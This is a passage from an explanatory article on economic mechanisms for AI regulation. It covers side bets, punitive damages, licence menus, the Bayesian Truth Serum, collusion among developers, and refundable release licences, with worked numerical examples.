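| Everyday fault, equally common in both | 0.30 | 0.30 | none works | none works |

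The reward depends only on how many times more likely the event is for a risky model than for a safe one, so it is the same in the first three rows. The fine is the reward multiplied by the odds against the event for a safe model, which are 9 to 1 for the incident and 999 to 1 for the disaster. If the probability of the event were one in a million for a safe model and four in a million for a risky one, the fine would be about 13.3 million.

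If one unit in the example is a million dollars, the fine for the rare disaster is $13.3 billion. Weil told AXRP that current insurance policies tend to cover at most about $10 billion, and insurers have since been withdrawing from AI. By April 2026, state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damages from corporate policies, according to a news report cited in CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). The bet also depends on a fine that is rarely due. Out of 1,000 risky developers that lied, 996 would keep their 40 and collect the reward. If the other four go bankrupt and pay only part of the fine, lying becomes profitable.

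A more frequent proxy reduces the fine only if it still distinguishes the types. For a safe model, the everyday fault in the fourth row is 300 times as common as the disaster, yet it requires a fine more than three times as large as the near miss does, and a reward 30 times as large. The last row could easily occur in practice. A model that can help design a pathogen may make no more everyday errors than one that cannot, so a regulator would learn nothing about the pathogen risk by counting errors.

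Insurers call a related problem basis risk. Parametric cover pays out quickly once a measurement crosses a threshold, but the payout may differ from the actual loss, as the Casualty Actuarial Society's *Beryl Missed Melissa Paid* explains. A side bet only has to make developers choose the right licence, so the proxy need not be harmful itself or match the size of the eventual loss. The payments could depend on an auditor's finding, provided that the developer cannot improve the finding without making the model safer.

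### Weil's punitive damages

Courts can never compensate for some catastrophes, so *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes making developers pay for that risk when a near miss occurs. A court would add punitive damages to the compensation for a victim's actual injury if the case was correlated with an uninsurable risk, even if nobody acted maliciously or recklessly. On average, the developer would then pay for all the harm it could expect to cause.

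In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil gives a formula for the punitive damages S in a particular case:

**S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)**

N is the expected uninsurable harm, meaning harm too large for anyone to compensate, judged by what the developer knew or should have known when it trained or released the system. CP is the plaintiff's own compensation, and CT is the total compensable harm the developer could expect to cause. EP measures how far precautions against the plaintiff's injury would also reduce the uninsurable risk. It is 1 if precautions that halve the risk of the injury also halve the uninsurable risk, and 0.2 if they cut the uninsurable risk by only 10%. EA is the average EP over all the compensable harms.

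If N is 300, CT is 10 and a plaintiff suffered a loss of 2, the punitive damages are 300 × 0.2 = 60 for an injury of average relevance to the uninsurable risk, and 30 for one half as relevant. If the developer suppresses half of the compensable harms without making a catastrophe any less likely, CT falls to 5 and the punitive damages in each remaining case double. The developer still expects to pay 300 in total, unless it eliminates compensable harms altogether.

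Weil's scheme puts a price on risk and lets the developer use its private knowledge to decide whether to release a model, without asking it for a report. This suits a government that doesn't know which precautions work. The regulator in the running example wants the information itself, but it could still use the near miss as the outcome for its bet.

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) raises four objections, including that using punitive damages this way would be unprecedented, might violate the US Constitution's Due Process Clause and would require a change affecting all of tort law. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil largely accepts the difficulty, calling the changes a big ask of the courts and legislation the likelier route.

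Trout also doubts that harms correlated with uninsurable risks will be easy to find. This is the most serious objection to a side bet, and Weil has no full answer to it. Weil told AXRP that the framework depends on developers expecting near misses, whether or not any occur. But in the comments on the same article, Weil concedes that the framework would work poorly if decision-makers expected such warnings to be rare, and that developers might learn to eliminate the warnings without doing much about the catastrophe. The formula gives weight to EP for that reason, but a court would have to estimate EP too.

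The remaining objections are about noise in courts' estimates. Trout expects these estimates to be improvised, highly variable and based on only part of the available information. The resulting signal would be so indirect that a developer might consider good lawyers a safer investment than safety measures. Weil replies that juries need only be right on average, because deterrence depends on the expected payment. That holds for a risk-neutral developer if spending on lawyers does not systematically lower the awards, which Trout doubts.

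The awards could also be too large to collect. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. At $10 million per life, roughly the figure US agencies use, N is $80 billion without counting future generations. Weil acknowledges that for a system with a very high chance of catastrophe, even the award for a near miss would be uninsurable. Trout's own scheme avoids this problem because developers pay their premiums in advance. In a February 2026 talk announced by Harvard College (2026), Weil still advocated punitive damages, together with insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities.

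### Paying for knowledge with a noisy signal

Side bets do not pay developers for the effort of estimating their risk. *Expert Incentives under Partially Contractible States* (Xia, 2025) studies how to pay for such effort when the truth comes out too late to base the payment on it. In Xia's example, a firm hires a consultant to predict a product's long-term profits but has to base the fee on early sales. The firm does not see the consultant's research or findings, and it cannot make the consultant pay anything back.

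Each possible truth gives a list of probabilities for the signals the firm might later observe. If no list is a weighted sum of the others, even with negative weights, the firm can choose payments that produce any expected fee it likes under each truth, as if it could observe the truth directly. It can therefore get the consultant to do any research the consultant is capable of, however noisy the signal. Any informative signal meets the condition on the lists when there are only two possible truths, but a yes-or-no signal cannot meet it when there are three.

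A noisy signal still raises the cost of the contract. Suppose the truth is "safe" or "risky", the signal matches it with probability 0.7, and the expert receives a fee only if the report agrees with the signal. The fee must be 2.5 for a correct report to earn 1 more on average than a wrong one. A correct report then earns 1.75 on average and a wrong one 0.75. That 0.75 does not motivate effort, because the expert earns it either way. If the signal matched the truth with probability 0.51, the fee would have to be 50 and a wrong report would earn 24.5 on average. With a perfect signal, the fee would be 1 and a wrong report would earn nothing.

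Xia also shows how to choose between two yes-or-no signals. Each answer has a ratio, which is its probability for a safe model divided by its probability for a risky one, or the reverse. A signal never costs more than the other if the gap between its two answers' ratios is at least as large in both versions. For the signal that is right with probability 0.7, the gap is about 1.905 in both. A signal that says "safe" half the time for a safe model and a fifth of the time for a risky one has gaps of 1.875 and 1.2, so it is always the more expensive choice.

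Xia's condition resembles Cremer and McLean's, but neither implies the other. Theirs concerns what different types of developer believe about the outcome, while Xia's concerns only the signal. Full surplus extraction is also impossible in Xia's setting, because the expert never pays.

Two of Xia's assumptions fit AI developers poorly. The first is that the expert can learn about the signal only by learning about the truth, but a developer may be able to run the regulator's test in advance. The second is that the expert cannot change the truth, but a developer runs the system and can influence whether an incident happens. Paying for agreement with the signal would therefore be dangerous, because a developer that reported "risky" and then had an incident would receive a bonus.

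### Rules that admit only compliant providers

Singh and colleagues ask which safety rules a regulator that sees only a model's behaviour can enforce through such stakes. In their setup, the provider privately knows the probability distribution of the evidence its model will produce, such as errors on a test. The procedure has three steps.

1. The provider pays an entry fee C and picks a licence from the regulator's menu.
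2. The regulator collects evidence by using the model, without access to its weights or training data.
3. The licence turns that evidence into the most the provider may earn, somewhere between zero and a cap R.

A provider pays a fee, C, for a licence. The menu succeeds if non-compliant providers can't expect any licence to pay them more than C, while every compliant provider can expect at least one to do so. Non-compliant providers then choose to stay out. For example, with a fee of 15 and payments capped at 250, a simple licence would pay 250 if the model passes a test and nothing if it fails. This licence deters non-compliant providers if their models pass at most 6% of the time (15/250), and attracts compliant providers if theirs pass more often than that.

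The main theorem is that a successful menu exists if and only if the evidence distributions that the rule forbids form a *credal set*. This is a set of probability distributions that is convex (any random mixture of distributions in the set is also in the set) and closed (it includes its own boundary).

The condition is necessary because expected earnings are averages. If neither of two models can expect to recover the fee, a provider that switches between them at random cannot either, so every menu that excludes both models also excludes their mixtures. The converse follows from the separating hyperplane theorem, as it did for side bets. The theorem gives a list of payments that is worth more on average under a compliant distribution than under any forbidden one. The regulator rescales the payments to stay between zero and R, so that the best forbidden distribution earns exactly C on average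 and the compliant one earns more.

A provider can pass a checklist of separate limits by randomly mixing models that each fail it. For example, a rule might require a model to give dangerous cyber help in fewer than 6% of test conversations and dangerous biological help in fewer than 6%. Model A gives dangerous cyber help in 10% of conversations and never gives dangerous biological help, while model B does the reverse. A provider that sends each user to A or B with equal probability has a rate of 5% on both and passes without improving either model. The regulator can't forbid such mixtures without also excluding an honest provider whose single model has a rate of 5% on both, because the test results look the same. Rules about a model's accuracy on its worst-served group have the same flaw. A limit on a weighted average of the two rates would avoid it, but would let a low rate on one danger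 offset a high rate on the other.

In a simulation with three forbidden distributions, a provider that mixed them equally obtained a profitable licence when the regulator checked against each one separately, but did not apply for one when the regulator checked against all their mixtures. In a second experiment, on classifying bird photographs, the regulator wanted to exclude models that relied on the background instead of the bird. With the fee of 15 and cap of 250, the licence of a model trained to avoid this shortcut grew to the cap, while an ordinary model never recovered its fee.

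The licence can also work as a running bet. Its value starts at C, and each new piece of evidence multiplies it by 1 + λ(h − τ), where h is the score, τ is the required average and λ is the size of the bet, which the provider chooses. Suppose a safe answer scores 1, an unsafe one scores 0, more than 90% of answers must be safe (τ = 0.9), and λ is 0.5. Each safe answer then multiplies the licence's value by 1.05, and each unsafe one multiplies it by 0.55. If exactly 90% of answers are safe, the average multiplier is 1, so the provider cannot expect a profit. If 95% are safe, the average multiplier is 1.025, and a licence that starts at 15 would typically reach the cap of 250 after about 170 answers.

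This design has two advantages over the side bet. The provider can never lose more than its fee, and the regulator needs to know only which distributions are unacceptable, not what each type of developer believes. But rare harms are no easier to handle. If the only evidence is whether a single disaster occurs, with probability 0.001 for a compliant model and at least 0.004 for a forbidden one, the best licence earns a compliant provider about 0.3% more than its fee. Any other cost of entering the market would cancel that gain. The guarantee also assumes rational providers that maximise expected profit, and Singh and colleagues note that responsibility for AI harm is often split among designers, data suppliers and deployers.

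### Outcomes the developer can influence

The bets described so far address *hidden information*, which is what the developer knows before it signs the contract. After signing, the developer can also act in ways the regulator does not see, which economists call *hidden action* or moral hazard. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) treats the two problems separately and adds partial verification, meaning evidence that rules out some false reports. This evidence makes lying harder but does not solve the hidden-action problem.

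In the running example, a risky developer that takes the light track expects to lose 40 on the bet because its chance of an incident is 0.4. Suppose it can lower that chance to 0.1 during the limited release by spending 25. The bet is then fair, so the developer gains 40 by lying and keeps 15 after paying the 25. A larger bet would not help, because a bet that is fair at 0.1 is fair at any size. A rarer outcome would not help either, because under the fine formula imitating a safe model always saves the developer exactly 40.

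The regulator therefore needs an outcome that costs more than 40 to fake. It also matters how the developer lowers the chance. If it spends the 25 on a lasting repair, the model is safe, and the developer's profit of 15 is a reasonable price for that. If it admits only careful users to the trial and drops the restriction afterwards, a dangerous model ends up on the light track because of the bet.

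A regulator can use the same bet to encourage care. Suppose an incident does harm worth 500. A fine of 450 if it happens and a reward of 50 if it doesn't are still fair to a developer with a 0.1 chance of an incident. The developer is then 500 worse off if an incident happens than if it doesn't, so it has as much reason to prevent one as society does. No developer could pay the corresponding fine for a catastrophe.

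Insurance can undo the effect of the side bet. Suppose an insurer cannot tell safe developers from risky ones and covers the fine of 120 for a premium of 12, the right price for a safe model. A risky developer that lies then pays 12 for an expected reward of 8, so its expected loss on the bet is 4 instead of 40. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) lists ways insurers limit such moral hazard, including deductibles, inspections and premiums based on individual risk, and argues for mandatory cover of catastrophic risks, ideally from one specialised insurer owned by the developers. A regulator that relies on a side bet has to make the developer pay a large part of the fine itself, unless the insurer can find out what the regulator could not.

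## Checking one developer's answer against others

A developer can influence a test or an incident count, and a disaster may come too late for anyone to collect a fine. In the auctions for which economists first proved full extraction, the seller didn't use a later outcome and could check each bidder's report only against the other bidders' reports, which arrive on the same day and which that bidder does not control. A regulator that oversees several AI developers could check each one's answer in the same way, provided that what one developer knows is evidence about what the others know.

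### Bets on another developer's report

Cremer and McLean's mechanism can start from a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Each bidder does best by bidding their true value, whatever the others do, but bidders with high values keep some profit. The lecture notes *Auctions 3* show how the seller can take that profit back. The seller works out what each type of bidder expects to earn in the auction, then adds a charge that depends only on the other bidders' bids. The charge is set so that its expected cost to each type equals those expected earnings.

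Suppose the two people from the earlier example, who each think the other has the same valuation with probability 2/3, bid for an object that each values at 10 or 20. A low-value bidder earns nothing in the auction. A high-value bidder earns 10 if the other's value is low, which averages 3.33. The seller recovers this 3.33 on average with the earlier bet, which pays each bidder 3.33 if the other reports 10 and charges them 6.67 if the other reports 20. Honesty is still the best strategy because a bidder's own report does not affect what the bet pays or charges them.

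The regulator in the running example can do the same. Its flat fees of 80 for the light track and zero for the strict one separate the two types but leave a risky developer with a rent of 40. Suppose there are two developers, and each believes with probability 0.8 that the other's model is the same type as its own. On top of these fees, the regulator charges each developer 53.33 if the other reports "risky" and pays it 13.33 if the other reports "safe", whichever licence the developer itself picks. A safe developer expects to break even on these extra payments and a risky one expects to lose 40, so neither keeps a rent. A developer doesn't have to trust the other's honesty when it picks a licence, but it does when it decides whether to take part.

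The regulator could instead attach the bet only to the light track and charge 40 for the strict one, as it did with incidents. That works even where no flat fees could separate the developers, but each developer then does best by being honest only if the other is honest too. If both always claim to be safe, each collects 13.33 for certain, and a risky developer ends with 53.33, compared with zero on the strict track. A bet on incidents avoids this problem because a model's behaviour does not depend on what developers expect of one another.

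Either way, the developers' risks must share causes that the regulator cannot see, such as an undisclosed training method that several companies use. If each model is dangerous for different reasons, one developer's report is no evidence about another's model. Weaker correlation also requires larger sums. With a probability of 0.51 instead of 0.8, the charge would be 1,020 and the payment 980. The version that applies the charge to everyone also needs full rank, a stricter condition than convex independence. Under full rank, no type's probabilities for the others' reports can be a weighted sum of the other types' probabilities, even with negative weights. Even at 0.8, one safe developer in five would owe 53.33 because of a rival's model, which a regulator would find harder to justify than a fine for an incident.

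### The Bayesian Truth Serum

To calculate these charges, the regulator must know how likely the developers' types are to match. Drazen Prelec, a professor at MIT, published a method in *Science* in 2004 that does not require this knowledge. In the Bayesian Truth Serum, each respondent answers a multiple-choice question and also predicts what share of respondents will choose each answer. A respondent who chooses answer a receives:

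**score = ln(x(a) / y(a)) + α × Σ x(k) ln(q(k) / x(k))**

Here x(a) is the share of respondents who chose a, and y(a) is the geometric average of the shares that respondents predicted for it. The first term, the information score, is positive if the answer is more common than people predicted. The sum, called the prediction score, runs over all possible answers k, and q(k) is the share the respondent predicted for k. It is zero for a perfect forecast and negative otherwise, so it works like the scoring rules for forecasters. The positive number α sets the weight of the prediction score.

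The method works because people can use their own evidence to estimate what others have seen. An expert who has seen a worrying test result should expect more experts to have seen one than a colleague who hasn't would. People who hold an opinion therefore predict a larger share for it than people who don't, and the average prediction tends to be lower than the holders' own. So they should expect their honest answer to be the one most likely to be surprisingly common, meaning more common than the group predicted on average.

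For example, suppose a survey asks whether the chance that a model trained with a given amount of computing causes a certain disaster is nearer 1% or 0.1%. Everyone initially thinks a dangerous situation, in which 60% of experts have seen worrying evidence, is as likely as a benign one, in which 20% have. By Bayes' rule, an expert with worrying evidence puts the probability of the dangerous situation at 75% and predicts that 50% of respondents will answer "1%". An expert with reassuring evidence puts both figures at about 33%. If all the experts answer honestly, the information scores are as follows.

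| | Share answering "1%" | Average prediction for "1%" | Score for "1%" | Score for "0.1%" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous situation | 60% | 43% | 0.34 | −0.34 |
| Benign situation | 20% | 36% | −0.59 | 0.24 |

A worried expert expects a score of 0.75 × 0.34 − 0.25 × 0.59, or about 0.11, for honestly answering "1%", and −0.19 for answering "0.1%". A reassured expert expects 0.05 for honestly answering "0.1%" and −0.28 for answering "1%". Both therefore expect to score higher by answering honestly, and the scoring doesn't require anyone to find out which situation is real.

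Honest answers form an equilibrium, meaning that each respondent does best by being honest if the others are, under several conditions:

- There are enough respondents that no single answer shifts the averages much.
- They share a common prior, although the organiser need not know it.
- Respondents with the same evidence make the same predictions, and respondents with different evidence make different ones.
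- They want the highest expected score and have no other stake in the result.

The scoring rule also has equilibria in which people don't answer honestly. If everyone swaps the two answers, and swaps the predictions to match, every score stays the same, because the formula doesn't depend on what the answers mean. If everyone flips a coin and predicts an even split, both answers score zero and nobody gains by being honest. Prelec proved that no equilibrium gives respondents a higher expected information score than the honest one. That is a reason to expect people to settle on honesty, but it doesn't guarantee that they will. Camara, Immorlica and Lucier (2025), in *Eliciting Informed Preferences*, write that, to their knowledge, every scheme that pays people according to how their answers relate to other people's also has dishonest equilibria.

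### Trout's AI Disaster Insurance Program

Trout proposed using the truth serum to price the government insurance described earlier. The scheme would be mandatory for developers of models trained above a threshold of effective compute, which is the number of computing operations multiplied by a factor for algorithmic efficiency. A government agency would estimate how bad various disasters would be, and a regular survey, perhaps yearly, would estimate how likely they are. Together, these estimates would set a scale of fees that developers pay for each training run until the next survey. The respondents would be public and private experts, including the developers themselves, and insurers and government agencies that have no conflict of interest. A developer that had not taken part in the latest survey could not train a new frontier model.

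Trout wants the fee to reward precautions, unlike the fees the US government charged nuclear plants for similar cover. Those fees depended only on a plant's maximum power output, so an operator could not lower them by running the plant more safely. Trout's sample survey question, however, is about "an AI trained on compute x". If the survey has no more specific questions, a careful developer and a careless one with equal compute would pay almost the same fee. The agency could avoid this by asking about each developer separately.

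The truth serum requires that respondents have no outside stake in their answers, but developers have one because a lower estimate means a lower fee. Trout offers three defences: paying much larger rewards, ignoring a developer's answer when calculating its own fee, and making sure most respondents are independent experts. To test these defences, suppose 100 people answer the question above, five of them on behalf of developers. The agency values the disaster at $100 billion and takes the simple average of the answers. In the dangerous situation the average is 0.64%, so the fee is $640 million per run.

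The agency could raise the value of each score point until lying no longer saves a developer money. A worried developer that answers "0.1%" instead of "1%" lowers the average by 0.009 percentage points and saves $9 million per run. Honesty is worth about 0.3 score points more to it than lying, so each point has to be worth $30 million, and several times that if the developer plans several runs. A laboratory can afford such stakes, but a worried university researcher would lose about $18 million on the information score if the situation turned out to be benign. Protecting all 100 respondents against that loss would cost $1.8 billion per survey, nearly three times the fee for a run. The defence is affordable only if the agency raises the stakes for developers alone.

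Leaving a developer's answer out of the calculation of its own fee stops it from lowering that fee, but the answer still counts towards its rivals' fees. By answering "1%" instead of "0.1%", it can add about $9 million to what each rival pays per run. Trout sees this as an advantage, because developers that agreed to give low answers would each be tempted to break the agreement. But they would be tempted to exaggerate the risk, so the rewards for honest answers still have to outweigh that temptation. If the survey asks about each developer separately, this method also discards the answer of the developer that knows most about the model.

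When 95 independent experts answer alongside five developers, each respondent can expect most answers to be honest, which makes honesty the best reply. But the experts also outweigh the developers in the average. If all five developers know that the chance is 1% and every expert thinks it is 0.1%, the average is 0.145%, and the fee is $145 million instead of $1 billion, even though every respondent was honest.

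The truth serum also gives a developer no reason to reveal evidence unrelated to anyone else's. Suppose a laboratory gets an alarming result from an internal model that no outsider can use. The result doesn't change how the laboratory expects others to answer, so it doesn't change the score it expects for answering "1%" or "0.1%". Multiplying both scores by a thousand still gives it no reason to reveal the result. This kind of survey can gather what many experts each know a little about, such as the general danger of a training method, but the regulator in the running example needs to know about one developer's model.

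Predictions based on public information cause a related problem. If everyone has just read that 60% of experts would answer "1%", they all predict 60%, and if 60% then give that answer, both answers score zero. Trout would therefore bar participants from surveying experts shortly before the government does. But anyone else could still publish a survey, and the government in effect publishes one itself, because last year's fee reveals last year's average. The ban protects the mechanism only if each year brings enough new private evidence.

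### Respondents who must pay to learn

Trout also expects larger rewards to make respondents work harder at estimating risk. They can in the example, where an expert who answers without looking at any evidence expects an information score of −0.05 at best, while one who looks first and answers honestly expects 0.07. If a point is worth $1 million, looking at the evidence raises the expert's expected payment by about $120,000, plus a little for a better prediction. But this assumes that the other respondents have looked too. If they all answer from the same press release, an expert who runs an expensive test learns nothing about their answers and earns nothing extra for it. Camara and colleagues note that the truth serum encourages honest reporting but does not necessarily encourage people to acquire information.

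One paper studies a company that wants to forecast demand for a new product, such as an AI model, when consumers do not yet know what it would be worth to them. Each participant first predicts the average amount that participants will say they would pay, and earns a large bonus for accuracy. Participants then state their own amounts in a procedure in which they may end up buying the product. If many people made the same mistake, for example by trusting the same advertisement, anyone who studied that mistake could predict the average better. The bonus therefore gives people a reason to keep learning until their remaining errors are unrelated, and unrelated errors cancel out in a large sample. In favourable equilibria, the average answer matches what fully informed consumers would have said. Even in the worst equilibrium, the estimate is no worse than one based only on what consumers believed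 beforehand.

A regulator could ask for a prediction before the answer, as this method does, but would not get the method's guarantee. The method relies on people having a personal reason to state the right amount, because they may have to buy the product at a price up to that amount. An expert who estimates the risk of someone else's model has no such reason. Camara and colleagues write that a scheme with payments alone would run into known impossibility results. They also prove that no mechanism gives a similar guarantee for some other statistics, which they suggest include the number of people who would buy at a given price.

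Larionov (2022) reports a much more optimistic result in a chapter of *Essays in Mechanism Design* written with three co-authors. With at least four participants, a designer can implement any decision rule without any participant incurring a cost of learning. The designer has them investigate so that each finding is uninformative by itself, but any two together reveal the truth. If one participant lies, the pairs that include the false finding disagree with the rest, so the designer can identify and ignore the liar. If the designer can also fine participants, three are enough. However, the model treats a finding that is uninformative by itself as free, whereas a laboratory pays for computing and staff whatever its tests show. The scheme also depends on preventing participants from sharing their findings, since any two who did would learn the truth.

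### Collusion

Developers that answer the same survey can coordinate their answers. Under the charge based on the other developer's report, two risky developers that report honestly each end with −13.33, because each pays 53.33 for the other's report. If both report "safe", each ends with 53.33. Their combined gain over honest reporting is 133.33, more than the 80 in rent that the charge was meant to take from the two of them.

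Respondents who collude can exploit the truth serum too. Suppose all respondents answer "0.1%" but predict that only 1% of them will. Each then has an information score of 4.6, and the prediction score subtracts 4.6 × α. If α is one half, the government pays everyone for 2.3 points and learns nothing. If α is 1, all respondents' points always add up to zero, so the whole group cannot profit, although a few members can still profit at the expense of the rest. Trout would fine collusion heavily and reward whistleblowers modestly.

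Economists have also tried to design contracts that make such agreements pointless. The best-known models reach different conclusions, mainly because they assume different numbers of participants. In *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation*, Laffont and Martimort (2000) consider a government deciding how much of a public good to provide to two people, each of whom privately places a high or low value on it. Their values are positively correlated, so the government could take the whole surplus if they acted separately. But an organiser can offer them a side contract that coordinates their lies and sets payments between them. The organiser cannot see their values either, so it has to give them reasons to be honest with each other.

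In this model, collusion leaves the government worse off. To extract the surplus, it would have to impose a large tax on each person when both report high values, and two people with high values would avoid the tax by having one report a low value. The government must therefore limit its penalties and rewards. People with high values keep some of the surplus, and the government reduces their share by providing less of the good than is efficient. Laffont and Martimort find that as the correlation shrinks, the result smoothly approaches the ordinary one for unrelated values. Collusion thus removes the strange jump in the standard theory, where even the smallest correlation makes private information worthless. If the correlation is almost perfect, the government again gets nearly everything it wants, because it can provide none of the good when the reports disagree, which rarely happens if people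 are honest.

In *Robustly Collusion-Proof Implementation*, Che and Kim (2006) find that collusion usually costs the designer nothing when there are more than two participants. Their method fixes the total amount the group receives. In their simplest example, a buyer needs one of two suppliers to do a job, and each supplier's cost is independent and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. An ordinary auction costs the buyer 2/3 on average, but suppliers that collude can push the price up to 1. The buyer can instead pay 2/3 to the supplier with the higher bid, which must then pay the other supplier its bid to do the job. The buyer then pays 2/3 whatever the suppliers agree between themselves, and the supplier with the lower cost still does the job.

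When participants' information is correlated, the designer must fix the group's total payment while keeping each member's expected payments from honesty and from every lie the same as before. With two participants who have two types each, the designer has 8 payments to choose and 12 equations to satisfy. Adding a third participant with three types makes it 36 payments and 29 equations. Che and Kim show that, for almost all probabilities, a solution exists if there are four or more participants, or if there are three and at least one has more than two types. The designer can then extract the full surplus even if the group colludes.

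This result is of limited use to an AI regulator, because in Che and Kim's model the designer's benefit depends on the decision and the payments, but not directly on what the participants know. For a regulator, the harm from a light-track licence depends on whether the AI model is risky. If every developer reports "safe", a fixed total payment protects the regulator's revenue but not the public. Che and Kim also assume that the participants are risk-neutral, can pay, and collude only after they have signed up. In the example, suppliers that consulted each other earlier would refuse the contract whenever their costs exceeded 2/3. It remained an open question whether a designer can cheaply stop a subgroup from colluding when information is correlated, and the most likely form of collusion among AI developers is a pact between two or three of the largest laboratories.

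Two other models allow for different kinds of collusion, though only in auctions. In *Optimal collusion-proof auctions* (2006), bidders can agree on whether to take part as well as on what to bid. The seller can still do as well as it would without collusion if at least one bidder stays outside the ring or there are several rings. In a chapter on repeated auctions, Larionov shows that a seller can take nearly the whole surplus from patient buyers by setting high minimum prices after any buyer abstains. But the buyers must all follow the same strategy, which rules out a cartel whose members take turns.

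### Competition without payments

Most AI regulators today can ask developers for advice but can't offer them bets. Callander and Li (2024) argue in *Regulating an Innovative Industry* that additional firms can then leave the regulator worse informed, and they give AI as one of their examples. In their model, an established firm and several entrants develop products from a new technology, and the best product takes the whole market. The firms know how good every product is. The regulator doesn't, and it hears their recommendations before deciding whether to approve the technology.

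An entrant earns nothing unless the regulator approves the technology, so it recommends approval whenever its own product would win, even if that product is harmful. The regulator therefore learns little from the entrant's recommendation. The established firm already profits from the current market and recommends approval only if it would earn more from the new one. That makes its recommendation believable, but the firm also opposes good technologies when a rival would profit from them.

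Suppose each new product has an even chance of being better than the current one. If the established firm is alone, it recommends approval half the time. With one entrant, there is a 75% chance that at least one product is better, but the established firm recommends approval only 37.5% of the time. With nine entrants, at least one product is almost certainly better, but the firm recommends approval only 10% of the time. A regulator that mainly wants to avoid harm approves only on that recommendation, so its probability of approving anything falls towards zero as more firms enter. Callander and Li suggest delaying competition in the new market, increasing it in the old one or allowing takeovers. Each reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

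The result depends on how the firms behave when they have nothing to gain. Callander and Li assume that they stay silent, but the model also has equilibria in which all of them tell the regulator the truth. The model excludes payments and hard evidence, and the regulator cannot commit to a rule. With payments, having more firms can help because each one supplies another report to bet on. It can also help because Che and Kim's method usually works only with three or more participants.

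## Contracts signed before the developer has finished learning

So far, the regulator has asked developers what they know at a single moment, but developers learn about a model in stages. An early version gives them some idea of what the model will be worth, and months of testing fill in the rest. If the regulator asks only once, some developers may have finished testing while others have barely begun, and this mixture violates convex independence. The regulator can instead offer a menu of terms before testing is over. Under this approach, which economists call *sequential screening*, the developer's choice from the menu reveals its early view, and its behaviour after the tests reveals what it has learned since.

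### Airline tickets with refunds

Courty and Li (1998), in *Sequential Screening*, explain the idea with airline tickets. Travellers often book before they know whether they will need to fly, but they know how uncertain their plans are. In one example, half the customers are leisure travellers who value the trip at $600 for certain. The other half are business travellers, whose trip is equally likely to be worth $1,000 or nothing to them. If the airline sells a non-refundable ticket for $600 and a fully refundable one for $1,000, it collects everything either group would pay.

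A refund can be partial. Suppose a seat costs the airline 1. One third of the customers are leisure travellers, whose trip is equally likely to be worth any amount between 1 and 2. The rest are business travellers, whose trip is equally likely to be worth any amount between 0 and 1 or between 2 and 3. The average value is 1.5 for both groups. Travellers learn the exact value of their trip just before departure.

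An airline that waits until then faces customers whose values are spread evenly from 0 to 3. Its best price is 2, at which a third of the customers buy and the airline earns an average of 1/3 per customer. Customers who value the trip at between 1 and 2 stay home, although the trip is worth more to them than the seat costs the airline.

The airline does better by selling two kinds of ticket in advance. One costs 1.5 and is non-refundable, while the other costs 1.75 and refunds 1 if the traveller cancels.

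| | Leisure traveller | Business traveller |
|---|---|---|
| Average worth of the ticket without a refund | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Average worth of the ticket with a refund of 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| Ticket chosen | 1.5, no refund | 1.75, refund of 1 |
| Airline's average profit | 0.5 | 0.75 |

Leisure travellers would never cancel for a refund of 1, so they won't pay extra for it. Business travellers cancel half the time, so the refund raises the ticket's average worth to them by 0.25. They are indifferent between the two tickets, but the airline could make them prefer the refundable one by lowering its price slightly. The airline earns 2/3 per customer, twice as much as by waiting. This is the whole surplus, because everyone flies exactly when the trip is worth more than the seat costs.

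### A licence with a refund

The same numbers can illustrate a licence to release an AI model widely. The licence replaces the ticket, and the expected harm to other people replaces the cost of the seat. A developer learns from testing how much profit a wide release would bring. A developer with steady prospects pays 1.5 for a licence without a refund. One with uncertain prospects pays 1.75 and gets 1 back if it withdraws the model after bad test results.

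Paying 1.75 with a refund of 1 if the model isn't released is the same as paying 0.75 at once and another 1 on release. The charge for releasing equals the expected harm, so the developer releases the model only if its profit exceeds that harm. Since the refund is smaller than the fee, a developer can't make money by applying with a model it never meant to release.

The illustration assumes that bad test results make a release less profitable. This is plausible for an unreliable model, which customers will not want. But in the running example, the abilities that make a model dangerous also make it valuable. Suppose the tests show an expected harm of 2.5 instead of 1, while the developer still expects a profit of 2. With a refund of 1, it releases the model anyway. To prevent this, the regulator would have to raise the refund to at least 2, but it would know to do so only if it had seen the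 results. A refund therefore works when the danger also hurts sales, but not when it comes from abilities that customers want.

### Why developers usually keep some rent

In Courty and Li's general model, a buyer starts as type H or L and later learns the good's value, v. The types make up shares f(H) and f(L) of the population, and for each type, G gives the probability that v is at or below any given level. The seller knows both distributions, which is a strong assumption for a regulator that has never seen the AI model. A contract consists of an advance payment a and a refund k. The buyer uses the good if v is higher than k and takes the refund otherwise, so the contract's expected worth to the buyer is the average of the larger of v and k, minus a.

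Type H is the one that values any given contract more. The best menu for the seller then follows in four steps.

1. The seller charges type L the full average worth of its contract, so L keeps nothing.
2. Type H could take L's contract at the same price. It would gain the difference between what the contract is worth to H and to L, which depends only on L's refund k:

**R(k) = ∫ [G_L(v) − G_H(v)] dv, from v = k to the highest possible value**

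3. Type H must keep at least R(k) under its own contract. The seller sets H's refund equal to the cost of the good, so that H uses the good only when it is worth more than it costs, and takes everything above R(k).
4. The seller chooses L's refund to maximise f(L) × S(k) − f(H) × R(k), where S(k) is the average surplus from selling to L.

How much rent remains depends on how the early types differ. In one of the two cases Courty and Li analyse, called *first-order stochastic dominance*, H's value is at least as likely as L's to exceed any given amount. For example, an ordinary model might earn between 0 and 2 and a promising one between 1 and 3, with all values equally likely and an expected harm of 1. With a refund of 1, the licence is worth 1.25 to an ordinary developer and 2 to a promising one. If the regulator charges 1.25 for it, a promising developer can keep 0.75.

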